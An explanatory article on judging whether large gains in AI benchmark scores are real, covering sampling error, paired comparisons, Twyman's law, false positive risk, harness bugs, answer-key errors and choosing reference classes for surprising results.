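# Checking suspiciously large gains in AI evaluations before reporting them

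## How a gain is measured and what can inflate it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, for measuring how well an AI system performs. Developers run benchmarks to choose between models, test whether a new prompt or tool helps, and back public claims about their products. They usually want to know the gain, which is the new version's score minus the old one's, in percentage points. When a minor change, such as one reworded instruction, raises a score by fifteen or twenty points, the system may really have improved that much, or something in the measurement may have produced the difference. Standard methods for distinguishing these cases are still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as only starting to appear.

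### From an item to a score

An evaluation consists of items, such as chemistry questions or bugs to fix in a software project. A program called the harness gives each item to the system being tested, collects the answer and gets a verdict on it. It then averages the verdicts to produce a score. If each verdict is a pass (1) or a fail (0), the score is the pass rate.

The system under test is a configuration, meaning a model together with its prompt, tools, sampling settings and surrounding code. For agents, which use tools over many steps, engineers call the surrounding code a scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any evaluation of an agent measures the scaffold and model together. The scaffold is part of the configuration, unlike the harness, which is part of the test.

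Each of these parts involves choices that can change the score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, examined each stage of the process and concluded that so many choices are left open that any two scores are hard to compare. According to The Decoder, a news site that covered the work, Epoch marked the scaffold and the provider through which the evaluator reaches the model as high-impact choices. Four popular software libraries run even GPQA-Diamond, an established test of graduate-level science, with different prompts and temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are).

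The computing resources available to an agent can affect its score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different resource allowances. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap between the tightest and most generous allowances, which is larger than the gap that often separates the top places on a leaderboard. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used the same method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and report fewer time-outs and less noise.

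Evaluators then score the answers. Code can compare an answer with a key or run a program's tests. This is objective and takes few resources, but it can fail a correct answer in an unexpected format. Where no key exists, evaluators often use a judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives the material to assess, the criteria, sometimes a reference answer, and an instruction to rate answers singly, in pairs or as a list. It returns a score, label or ranking, and can add an explanation and suggestions for improvement. Judges can grade open-ended work that code cannot, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need checking against human ones.

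When an index gives equal weight to tests of different sizes, each task in a smaller test has more effect on the overall score. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index that gives equal weight to three tests with 132, 66 and 124 tasks, so one task in the 66-task test moves the index twice as much as one in the 132-task test.

The last choice is the baseline, the configuration against which the gain is measured. Chan gives an example from 2024 in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*. OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and compared this with other models' scores. GPT-4o had written out its reasoning before answering, but the other models had not. Under the method used for the others, it scored 87.2%, so 1.5 points of its apparent lead came from the prompt.

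Both sides of a comparison must be scored with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, or the comparison picks up differences in grading, according to *Best Practice* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, is less strict about prompts and settings. Finding the most that each model can do may require a different prompt for each, while testing a prompt requires keeping everything else the same.

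### How far a score moves by chance

Suppose a configuration passes 100 of 200 items. Another 200 questions of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of possible questions. The standard error then measures how far the score typically lands from the score on the whole pool. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ independent items it is

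$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A single pass-or-fail verdict has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a pass. Averaging $n$ verdicts divides the variance by $n$, and the square root of the result is the standard error of the score. With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 200$, this is $\sqrt{0.25/200} \approx 0.035$, or about 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so for a score of 50% it runs from roughly 43% to 57%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. On a 66-item agent test, the standard error at 50% is about 6 points.

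The formula assumes that items are independent, but in many benchmarks they aren't. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a system that misreads the passage tends to get several of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this using real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent either, so three attempts at each of 66 tasks don't count as 198 independent items. Miller recommends averaging the attempts within each item, then computing the error across items.

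Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of chance variation in scores. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently from run to run. Rerunning the same test shows only prediction noise, but that alone can be considerable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run they picked.

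Whether the error bar on a gain should include data noise depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on that population. Most people who publish a gain want readers to believe it holds for the wider population, and that claim needs the larger error bar that includes data noise.

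Even that error bar may be too narrow, since the formula leaves out variation from prompt wording and the choice of judge. A 2026 analysis by Messing, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), estimated that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### Comparing two configurations on the same items

A gain is the difference between two noisy scores. If the two configurations answered different sets of 200 questions and both scored near 50%, each score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the gain would have a standard error of $\sqrt{3.5^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 5$ points. The gain would then have to reach about 10 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

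Giving both configurations the same questions does better. Wang compares the situation to two students. If one scores 50% on this year's exam and the other 60% on last year's, last year's exam may simply have been easier. If both sat the same exam, that excuse is gone. In symbols, the variance of the difference between scores $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

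Language models tend to find the same items hard, so the covariance is usually positive and the last term takes noise away.

With pass-or-fail items the arithmetic becomes very simple. Call an item a fix if the new configuration passes it and the baseline fails it, and a break if the reverse happens. Fixes and breaks together are the discordant items. With $f$ fixes and $b$ breaks,

$$\text{gain} = \frac{f - b}{n}$$

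Items that both configurations pass or both fail add nothing to the numerator. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) states that they hold no information about a difference. They still count in $n$, so they affect the size of the gain in points, but not the evidence for which configuration is ahead.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, in which both methods pass 7, both fail 4, and the new method fixes 8 and breaks 1. The score rises from 40% to 75%, a gain of 35 points, but only the nine items whose results changed provide evidence for it. McNemar's test, the standard one for this situation, calculates the probability that nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1, which is about 4%.

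The same gain can therefore rest on strong or weak evidence, and the two percentages alone don't show which. A rise from 50% to 55% on 200 items is a net gain of ten passes. If it consists of 11 fixes and 1 break, 12 flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. If it consists of 30 fixes and 20 breaks, 50 flips would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

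When item-level results are missing, Wang suggests a rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is about equal to that of a single score on many benchmarks. For 200 items and a score of 50%, this puts the paired threshold near 7 points, compared with 10 unpaired. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 items, Wang's thresholds are 11 points unpaired and 8 paired. If the evaluator uses pairing and also averages many answers per item, the threshold falls to between 2 and 4 points.

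*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard and found that a paired design needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than an unpaired one for the same statistical power. In 11 of the 40, the benchmark was still too small to reliably detect a gap of the size shown. Pairing also requires the baseline's result on every item, so a percentage copied from a press release is not enough.

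### When a gain is suspicious

The first check is whether sampling noise could explain the gain. By Wang's rule, a gain of 20 points on 200 shared items is nearly six standard errors, which all but rules out luck for a single comparison planned in advance. McNemar's test can't show what caused the difference.

In Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, an Anthropic engineer describes a newer model that outscored an older one on a task involving database queries. The newer model habitually capped the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once the engineer repaired the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

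A gain can also be compared with past gains on the same test. If ten earlier prompt edits each moved the score by a point or two, an eleventh that moves it by fifteen needs an explanation. So does a gain that seems too large for its supposed cause. A fifteen-point gain is easier to accept from a new generation of model than from one added sentence. Neither comparison proves an error, since one sentence can fix a formatting problem that was causing a third of the answers to be marked wrong, but such results deserve a closer look before anyone reports them.

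Under Anthropic's own stricter rule, nobody there takes any score at face value until someone has looked into the evaluation and read some of the transcripts. Ordinary published scores may not need that much caution. Epoch AI reran GPQA for leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that most developers' reported figures agreed closely with its own. But those scores were for finished models on a well-known test, which is a very different case from an unexpected jump after a small edit.

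### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

A bathroom scale illustrates what a check can establish. If someone steps on it three times in a minute and reads 72.4, 72.5 and 72.4 kg, the scale has good repeatability, meaning that its readings agree when nothing about the measurement changes. The entry *repeatability condition of measurement* in JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology lists these unchanged conditions as the same procedure, operators, instrument, operating conditions and place, over a short time.

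Results are reproducible if they agree when the team or setup changes. If a nurse weighs someone on a clinic's scale and gets a different weight from the one measured on another scale, the results do not reproduce. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) includes the place, the operators and the measuring system among the changed conditions. Computer scientists have used the word less consistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, and its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* defines a "reproduced" result as one that a different team obtained with the same setup. Anyone who writes that a gain "reproduced" should therefore say what changed and what stayed the same.

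Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim someone makes from it. If a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too high, consistent readings of 72.4 kg do not support the claim that its owner weighs 72.4 kg. Even an accurate weight would be weak support for a claim about fitness. Chehbouni and colleagues connect validity with systematic error, which shifts every reading in the same direction, and reliability with random error, which scatters the readings.

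A fault in a benchmark inflates a gain only when it affects the two configurations differently. If it affects both equally, the error cancels in the subtraction, just as a scale that always reads 2 kg too high still gives a correct figure for weight lost. For example, a grader that rejects answers in one particular format doesn't distort the comparison if both configurations use that format equally, but if only the baseline uses it, the measured gain will include points that come only from the change in format.

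### Four explanations for a large gain

Wrong answer keys, a defective harness or a badly configured baseline can create or enlarge a gain. If the developer tried many configurations and reported the best, part of its lead is luck (the winner's curse). The gain may also be a judge artefact, which comes from how the judge works and not from the quality of the answers. Or the new configuration may really be better.

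A gain can have more than one cause. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 where the answer key had 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness no agent could reproduce exactly. After repairs to the test, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. The repairs removed faults in the test, while the new scaffold changed the configuration and may have brought a real improvement. Separating their contributions to the 53-point gain would require running the model with the old scaffold on the repaired test.

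## Whether a surprising gain should be presumed false

The four explanations for a large gain are rarely equally likely before anyone starts checking. How likely a developer thinks each one is at the start affects how thoroughly they check the gain and what they should conclude if the checks are inconclusive. People who run experiments on websites have long argued that a surprising result should be presumed wrong until shown otherwise. A series of enormous gains by AI systems in 2025 and 2026 turned out to be real, which counts against that view.

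### Twyman's law

Twyman's law, named after the market researcher Tony Twyman, holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. The argument for it is that errors produce such figures more often than real changes do. If a company's user count doubles overnight, for example, the cause is more likely to be a logging fault than real growth.

Ron Kohavi, who worked on experiments at Amazon, Microsoft and Airbnb, has applied the law to A/B tests, in which a website shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compares what they do. Kohavi (2023), in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, recalls invoking it many times when colleagues presented extreme results, and estimates that in about nine cases out of ten they found a problem that invalidated the result. This is a recollection and not a count, and it covers only results that already looked too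 good. But it draws on tens of thousands of experiments, in which a lift of more than 10% in a key metric was extremely rare. (A lift is a relative change, so a rise from 2% to 3% is a lift of 50% but a gain of one point.)

In 2023 the marketing researchers Biswas, Abell and Chacko published an A/B test in which changing a website's square elements to curved ones raised the click-through rate from 7.19% to 11.18%, a lift of 55%. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) doubted this result because the lifts they knew from large companies were typically under 1%. They repeated the comparison on three much busier websites. They assigned users to versions at random and fixed the metric and the length of each test beforehand. At SeaWorld Orlando, a theme park, they changed square buttons to round ones across the site for six weeks. On two Norwegian shopping sites,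 Obs and Obs-BYGG, they changed only the add-to-cart button, from round to square, for 16 weeks. The table gives every result as the effect of rounding.

| Test | Sample | Lift | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 919 visits | 55% | 0.037 |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million users | 0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG | 2.3 million users | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs | 2.0 million users | 0.73% | 0.09 |
| Three replications combined | 7.1 million users | 0.21% | 0.08 |

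The small sample was enough to explain the original figure, even without a bug. Kohavi and colleagues calculated that reliably detecting a 2% lift on the original site would have taken about 516,000 users per version, and the test had fewer than 500 visits per version. If the true lift was 2%, the test had about a 3% chance of detecting it, and a statistically significant result would have exaggerated the lift by a factor of about 28 on average.

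The replications were not exact copies. The original website no longer exists, and the new tests differed in country, in which buttons changed and in which clicks counted. The large effect could have been real on that one site, but Kohavi and colleagues doubt that such differences could explain a roughly hundredfold gap, and the original paper's title made a general claim about rounded shapes. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large tests of four published design tips, including rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. All eight effects were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Two were statistically significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction.

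### The false positive risk

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the change does nothing. Many people misread a p-value below 0.05 as a less than 5% chance that the result is a fluke. The probability that the change does nothing, given a significant result, depends on how many of the ideas that people test actually work.

Let $s$ be the share of ideas that truly work, $w$ the power (the chance that a test detects an idea that works), and $a$ the chance that a useless idea wins anyway. Useless ideas make up $1-s$ of the total and produce false wins at rate $a$, while working ideas produce true wins at rate $w$. By Bayes' rule, the share of wins that are false is

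$$P(\text{no effect} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{a(1-s)}{a(1-s) + ws}$$

The false positive risk is the share of statistically significant wins that are false. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) sets $a$, the chance that a useless idea produces a win, at 2.5%, because the usual 5% threshold is split equally between false wins and false losses. If 10% of 1,000 ideas truly work and the tests have 80% power, the 100 working ideas produce 80 wins on average and the 900 useless ones produce 22.5, so 22% of the 102.5 wins are false.

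A success rate of 10% is no pessimist's invention. It is the figure that Kohavi and colleagues give for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, from published estimates. The risk rises quickly when fewer ideas work or when tests are too small:

| Share of ideas that work | Risk at 80% power | Risk at 50% power | Risk at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (Microsoft) | 5.9% | 9.1% | 20.0% |
| 15% (Bing) | 15.0% | 22.1% | 41.5% |
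| 10% (Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix) | 22.0% | 31.0% | 52.9% |
| 8% (Airbnb search) | 26.4% | 36.5% | 59.0% |

Kohavi and colleagues apply the formula to a published test that was headlined as a 337% increase in conversions. On the old page, 3 of 82 visitors converted, and on the new one, 12 of 75 did, with a p-value of 0.009. The test had about 3% power to detect even a 10% lift. At that power, and assuming Microsoft's generous success rate of one idea in three, 63% of wins would be false. Lowering that risk to 5% would require a p-value threshold of 0.0016.

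The same arithmetic applies to prompts. Suppose a developer tests prompt edits on a 200-item benchmark, where the gain has a standard error of about 3.5 points and must reach about 7 points to be significant. If one edit in ten truly adds 2 points and the rest add nothing, the test detects a useful edit about 8% of the time, and about 73% of the significant gains are false. The real gains are overstated too, because a 2-point edit reaches significance only when its measured gain is about 7 points or more.

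These percentages are averages over all wins, and wins just past the threshold account for most of the risk. If a single planned comparison on the same 200 items shows a gain of 20 points, the formula gives almost no probability that the gain is due to chance. The usual worry about the largest gains must therefore be something other than chance.

### Why a tiny p-value gives no protection against a bug

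A significance test assumes that the harness worked and that the scores measure what they are supposed to. A bug breaks that assumption and produces a real difference between the two sets of scores, which recurs whenever someone runs the same code. Adding more items therefore lowers the p-value without fixing the bug.

Microsoft once ran an experiment on its search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because these looked more useful by comparison. The measurements were correct, but taking them as evidence of a better search engine would have been badly wrong at any sample size.

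Another apparent gain in the 2012 paper came from a counting error. Engineers added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. The code slowed the page slightly, yet users seemed to click more. Websites often record a click by sending a small request to a server, and some of these requests get lost when the browser moves to the next page too fast. The delay gave more of them time to arrive, so the site counted clicks it had previously missed.

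Bayes' rule shows what a large sample can and can't do here. Once chance is out of the running, two explanations remain, a fault and a real improvement, and the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(\text{fault} \mid \text{large gain})}{P(\text{real} \mid \text{large gain})} = \frac{\text{share of changes where a fault adds this much}}{\text{share of changes that truly add this much}}$$

The odds that a large gain comes from a fault rather than a real improvement do not depend on the number of items in the evaluation. Suppose that in 1,000 prompt edits, a fault adds 15 points nine times and a real improvement adds 15 points once. Then nine in ten of the large gains come from faults, whether the p-value is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Kohavi's estimate for extreme web results implies similar odds.

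To change these odds, a developer needs evidence that would look different if there were a fault. Transcripts can provide it if they show clearly correct answers to questions that were clearly answered wrong before. So can a similar gain on a test that different people built with separate code.

### Large gains that were real

Kohavi's best-known example goes against the presumption. A Bing employee's idea for changing how advertisements displayed their titles had waited for months because nobody thought it was worth much. Within hours of the start of the test, an automatic alert warned that revenue was too high. Such alerts usually indicate a serious bug, such as logging each payment twice, but this time there was no bug. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a textbook with the same title as the 2012 paper, Kohavi puts the increase at 12% of Bing's revenue, then worth over $100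 million a year in the United States alone. The team replicated the result several times over a long period. In the chapter *Introduction and Motivation*, Kohavi draws the lesson that the value of an idea is hard to judge in advance.

Large, genuine jumps have become much more common in AI. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. Later that month, henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reported that the model had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch had found errors in some of its problems and revised the set, so the two scores come from different versions of the test.

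A sceptic could suspect that the answers had leaked into the training data. The best reply is evidence from outside the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement mentions that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, whose answers could not have leaked because they did not exist yet. Epoch has since built a test on this idea. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Epoch states them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, and a model has to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget.

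Hacking ability has also jumped, and one evaluation of it had both a large gain and a fault. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the British government institute built without any intentional way in. The institute switched off the models' safeguards and let the models attack it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The results surprised the builders, who had expected the test to last much longer, as Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

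The institute also disclosed a setup error, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as a head start for the model. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed, the error alone can't explain why the newer models did better. But the error still weakens the claim that the newer models could have broken in from the intended starting point, because the extra access may have helped only a model skilled enough to exploit it. All twelve attempts were also on one network, so they count as a single test item, however consistent the results.

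A second evaluator's results make the general improvement hard to doubt. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its own tests, which were independent of the institute's setup. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on FrontierCyber, a test on real software and hardware, rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average rose from 27% to 59%. Astra scored higher on everything except the top category, but the gains vary widely, which is a reason not to treat any one of them as the size of the overall improvement.

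AI hacking ability has already grown faster than earlier trends suggested. Before April 2025, no model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded on them 73% of the time. The institute also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought this length was doubling every 8 months, which implies slightly less than threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. An evaluator relying on the older estimate would have found genuine results suspicious.

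The evidence from training is harder to interpret. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, before it is trained to solve problems or follow instructions. OpenAI's figures were published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and the evaluation organisation METR then analysed them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) covers 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

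*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bend appeared because OpenAI fixed a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, so the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived at once. If so, the models really are better, but the new pace is unlikely to last. Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into higher test scores. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has noted that two broader measures of capability show no such bend, and tentatively explains this by differences in how well models use several output tokens. Although the loss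 data give good reason to expect strong new models, they do little to support any particular benchmark gain.

### Which past changes to compare with

The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because their evidence comes from different kinds of change. Kohavi's evidence comes mostly from small edits to mature products, where engineers had already found most of the large improvements. The gains in mathematics and hacking came from new models, which took a great deal of research and computing power to build. Whether a surprising gain should be presumed false can therefore depend on which set of past cases, or reference class, it is compared with.

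A hypothetical team has recorded the causes of its large gains. Of its 300 prompt edits, eight were followed by gains of 15 points or more, of which two were real and six came from faults. Of its 20 switches to a new model, nine were followed by such gains, of which eight were real and one came from a fault. Based on this record, the estimated chance that the next large gain comes from a fault is 75% after a prompt edit but 11% after a switch to a new model, even though faults were more frequent per change with new models (one in 20, against one in 50). New models bring new answer formats and new ways for a harness to fail, but they also bring real improvements far more often than prompt edits do.

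These percentages are rough because there are so few cases, but unlike Kohavi's nine in ten, they come from the team's own tests. A developer without such records can at least avoid judging a gain by results of an obviously different kind. For example, GPT-6 Astra's near-completion of FrontierMath Tier 4 is no reason to believe that adding a sentence to a prompt raised an old model's score by 15 points.

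The past gains used for comparison also have to come from a similar kind of measure. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, though Astra was behind Fable 5.1 on the software engineering part of the index. The 4-point gain from Sol to Astra looks modest, but the gain on Irregular's easy challenges was 49 points. These figures can't be compared directly because the index isn't in percentage points, but scores on single tests vary more than an average of many. A 40-point gain on one test may therefore be ordinary for a new model, while a proportionally similar gain on a broad index would need an explanation.

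Some changes don't fit neatly into either class. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with a different setup, called a provider adapter, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI's announcement gave the higher figure.

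That is a difference of 37 points with the same model. ARC Prize calls these setups harnesses, but a rule about which notes a model keeps is part of the configuration in the sense used here. A developer may therefore be right to count the difference as a real improvement to the whole system, though not to the model. Someone who compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's score under the standard setup would credit the new model with points that came from the adapter.

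The label on a change, such as "new model" or "new prompt", is only a first guess at the reference class. It helps to ask what the change could have done to the items that flipped from fail to pass. Adding a sentence about answer format to the prompt can make the grader accept answers it had been rejecting, but it is very unlikely to teach the model chemistry. If the flipped items are hard chemistry problems and the baseline's answers had no formatting trouble, the gain should be presumed false under Twyman's law.

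### Checking only some of the results

Any presumption of this kind also affects which results people examine. People tend to examine unwelcome results more than welcome ones. For example, a developer will look for a bug if a new prompt lowers the score by ten points, but will announce a ten-point gain without looking for one.

Investigating surprising losses but not surprising gains distorts the record even when everyone is honest. Say a team tests 100 prompt edits, none of which has any effect. Faults in the harness add 10 points to five of the results and subtract 10 points from another five, so the average gain is zero. If the team investigates only the five drops and repairs them correctly, the average gain rises to half a point, and the record contains five impressive gains and no losses.

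A team that took Twyman's law to mean "check the good news" would make the opposite mistake. It would remove the five false gains but keep the five false drops, and it would probably abandon an idea if a fault had hidden a real improvement. Anthropic's disappointing 42% on CORE-Bench turned out to come partly from a faulty grader, which a team that checked only high scores would have missed. Which results count as good news also depends on the reader. A low score on a hacking test disappoints someone selling a security product but reassures someone deciding whether a model is safe to release.

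People reacted very differently to implausible results from two tests of nearly the same design change. The Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, changed the corners of a donation box from square to round and measured an effect of −15%. According to Kohavi and colleagues, the staff found this too large to believe and asked an outside statistician, who noticed that the two groups were unbalanced. The new version's group should have held 50% of the data, but a bug had let its share drift between 50% and 100%. In the other test, a journal published the 55% lift from curved elements, although that result was much less plausible.

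The order in which results arrive can have the same effect as their direction. To correct for this, Kohavi and colleagues borrow the time-reversal heuristic from the statistician Andrew Gelman. If the three large replications had come first, with millions of users and almost no effect, hardly anyone would have believed a later test with 919 visits and a 55% lift. A developer can apply the heuristic to a benchmark by imagining that a much larger test of the same prompt had come first and found almost no gain, then asking whether the new result would overturn it.

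Some checks avoid the problem because they don't use the outcome. Web experiment software commonly compares the number of users in each group with the planned split. In another study from the same rounded-shapes paper, the planned split was even, but the curved advertisements received 65,495 views and the sharp-angled ones 83,331, which is 46 standard errors from an even split. That imbalance shows that something went wrong, whichever version won. The nearest equivalent in an AI evaluation is to count how many items each configuration attempted, finished and had scored. If the baseline has 200 scored items and the new version has 171, someone should find out what happened to the other 29 before discussing the gain.

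When a check depends on the score, a team can set the trigger in advance and apply it to both gains and losses, for example by examining every change of more than ten points. Bing's revenue alert was useful because it went off at good news, when people were least inclined to look for a bug.

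## The view that the fault lies in the test, the data or the baseline

Ehud Reiter argues in *Do a sanity check on your experiments* that developers who doubt a gain should first look for ordinary mistakes: flawed data, buggy code, and models that get the right answer without doing the task. Reiter, a computer scientist who works on machine-generated text, thinks these are so common that experimenters should expect them. Software engineers assume at least one bug per 100 lines even in well-tested commercial code, and most research code gets no such testing.

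### An hour or two of reading

Reiter recommends manually reading samples of the training and test data, the system's outputs and the evaluation results, looking for anything strange. This takes an hour or two and catches many faults, though not all. One student looked at the training data for a research competition and saw that much of it made no sense, and Reiter agreed that entering would be a waste of time. When another student got 100% on a difficult task with a simple model, Reiter's first guess was that the model had already been exposed to the test data.

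Reiter's main evidence comes from ReproHum, a project that tries to reproduce published experiments on language systems. The team took experiments from five papers and found bugs, misreported numbers or similar problems in all five. In one case two systems had identical scores, which seemed unlikely, and the team traced this to a bug in the code that prepared the outputs for evaluation.

Five papers is a small sample. Even if only 55% of papers had such problems, all five papers in a sample would have them about one time in 20. The count also covers errors of very different sizes, so it can't be used to estimate how often an error creates a large gain. The project covered only evaluations by human raters. Reiter (2024), in *Common flaws in NLP evaluation experiments*, suspects that automatic evaluations are just as bad, but the project didn't test this.

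Reading 30 random items takes an hour at two minutes each. The sample has a 96% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one item in ten, but only a 26% chance for a fault that affects one in a hundred. When a gain is suspicious, the best items to read are the discordant ones, which either the baseline or the new system got right, but not both. If a 15-point gain on 200 items comes from 36 items that only the new system got right and 6 that only the baseline did, one person can read all 42 in about an hour and a half.

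### Wrong answer keys

In 2026 Epoch AI found that its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, had far more errors than it had thought. At the original release it had estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

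After the repair, GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, the hardest part, rose from 35% to 73%. Epoch scores models on the problems it keeps private, 48 before the repair and 41 after. If each score comes from a single run, GPT-5.5 passed 17 problems before and 30 after. Removing seven problems it had failed would raise 17 out of 48 to 17 out of 41, or 41%. If it then passed all 12 corrected problems, it would reach 29 out of 41, or 71%. So nearly every faulty problem must have been lowering the model's score, and at least one extra pass came from something else, such as ordinary variation between runs.

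Anyone who copied a 35% baseline from the old page and ran a new configuration on the repaired test could have reported a 38-point gain for a change that did nothing. To catch this error, evaluators can record the dataset version used for each result and rerun the baseline if the versions differ.

When the baseline and the new configuration are scored on the same version of a test, errors in the answer key tend to hide gains. An error takes a point away only from a system that answered correctly, so it lowers the scores of strong systems most. Errors in the key can create a gain only if the new configuration matches them more often than the baseline does.

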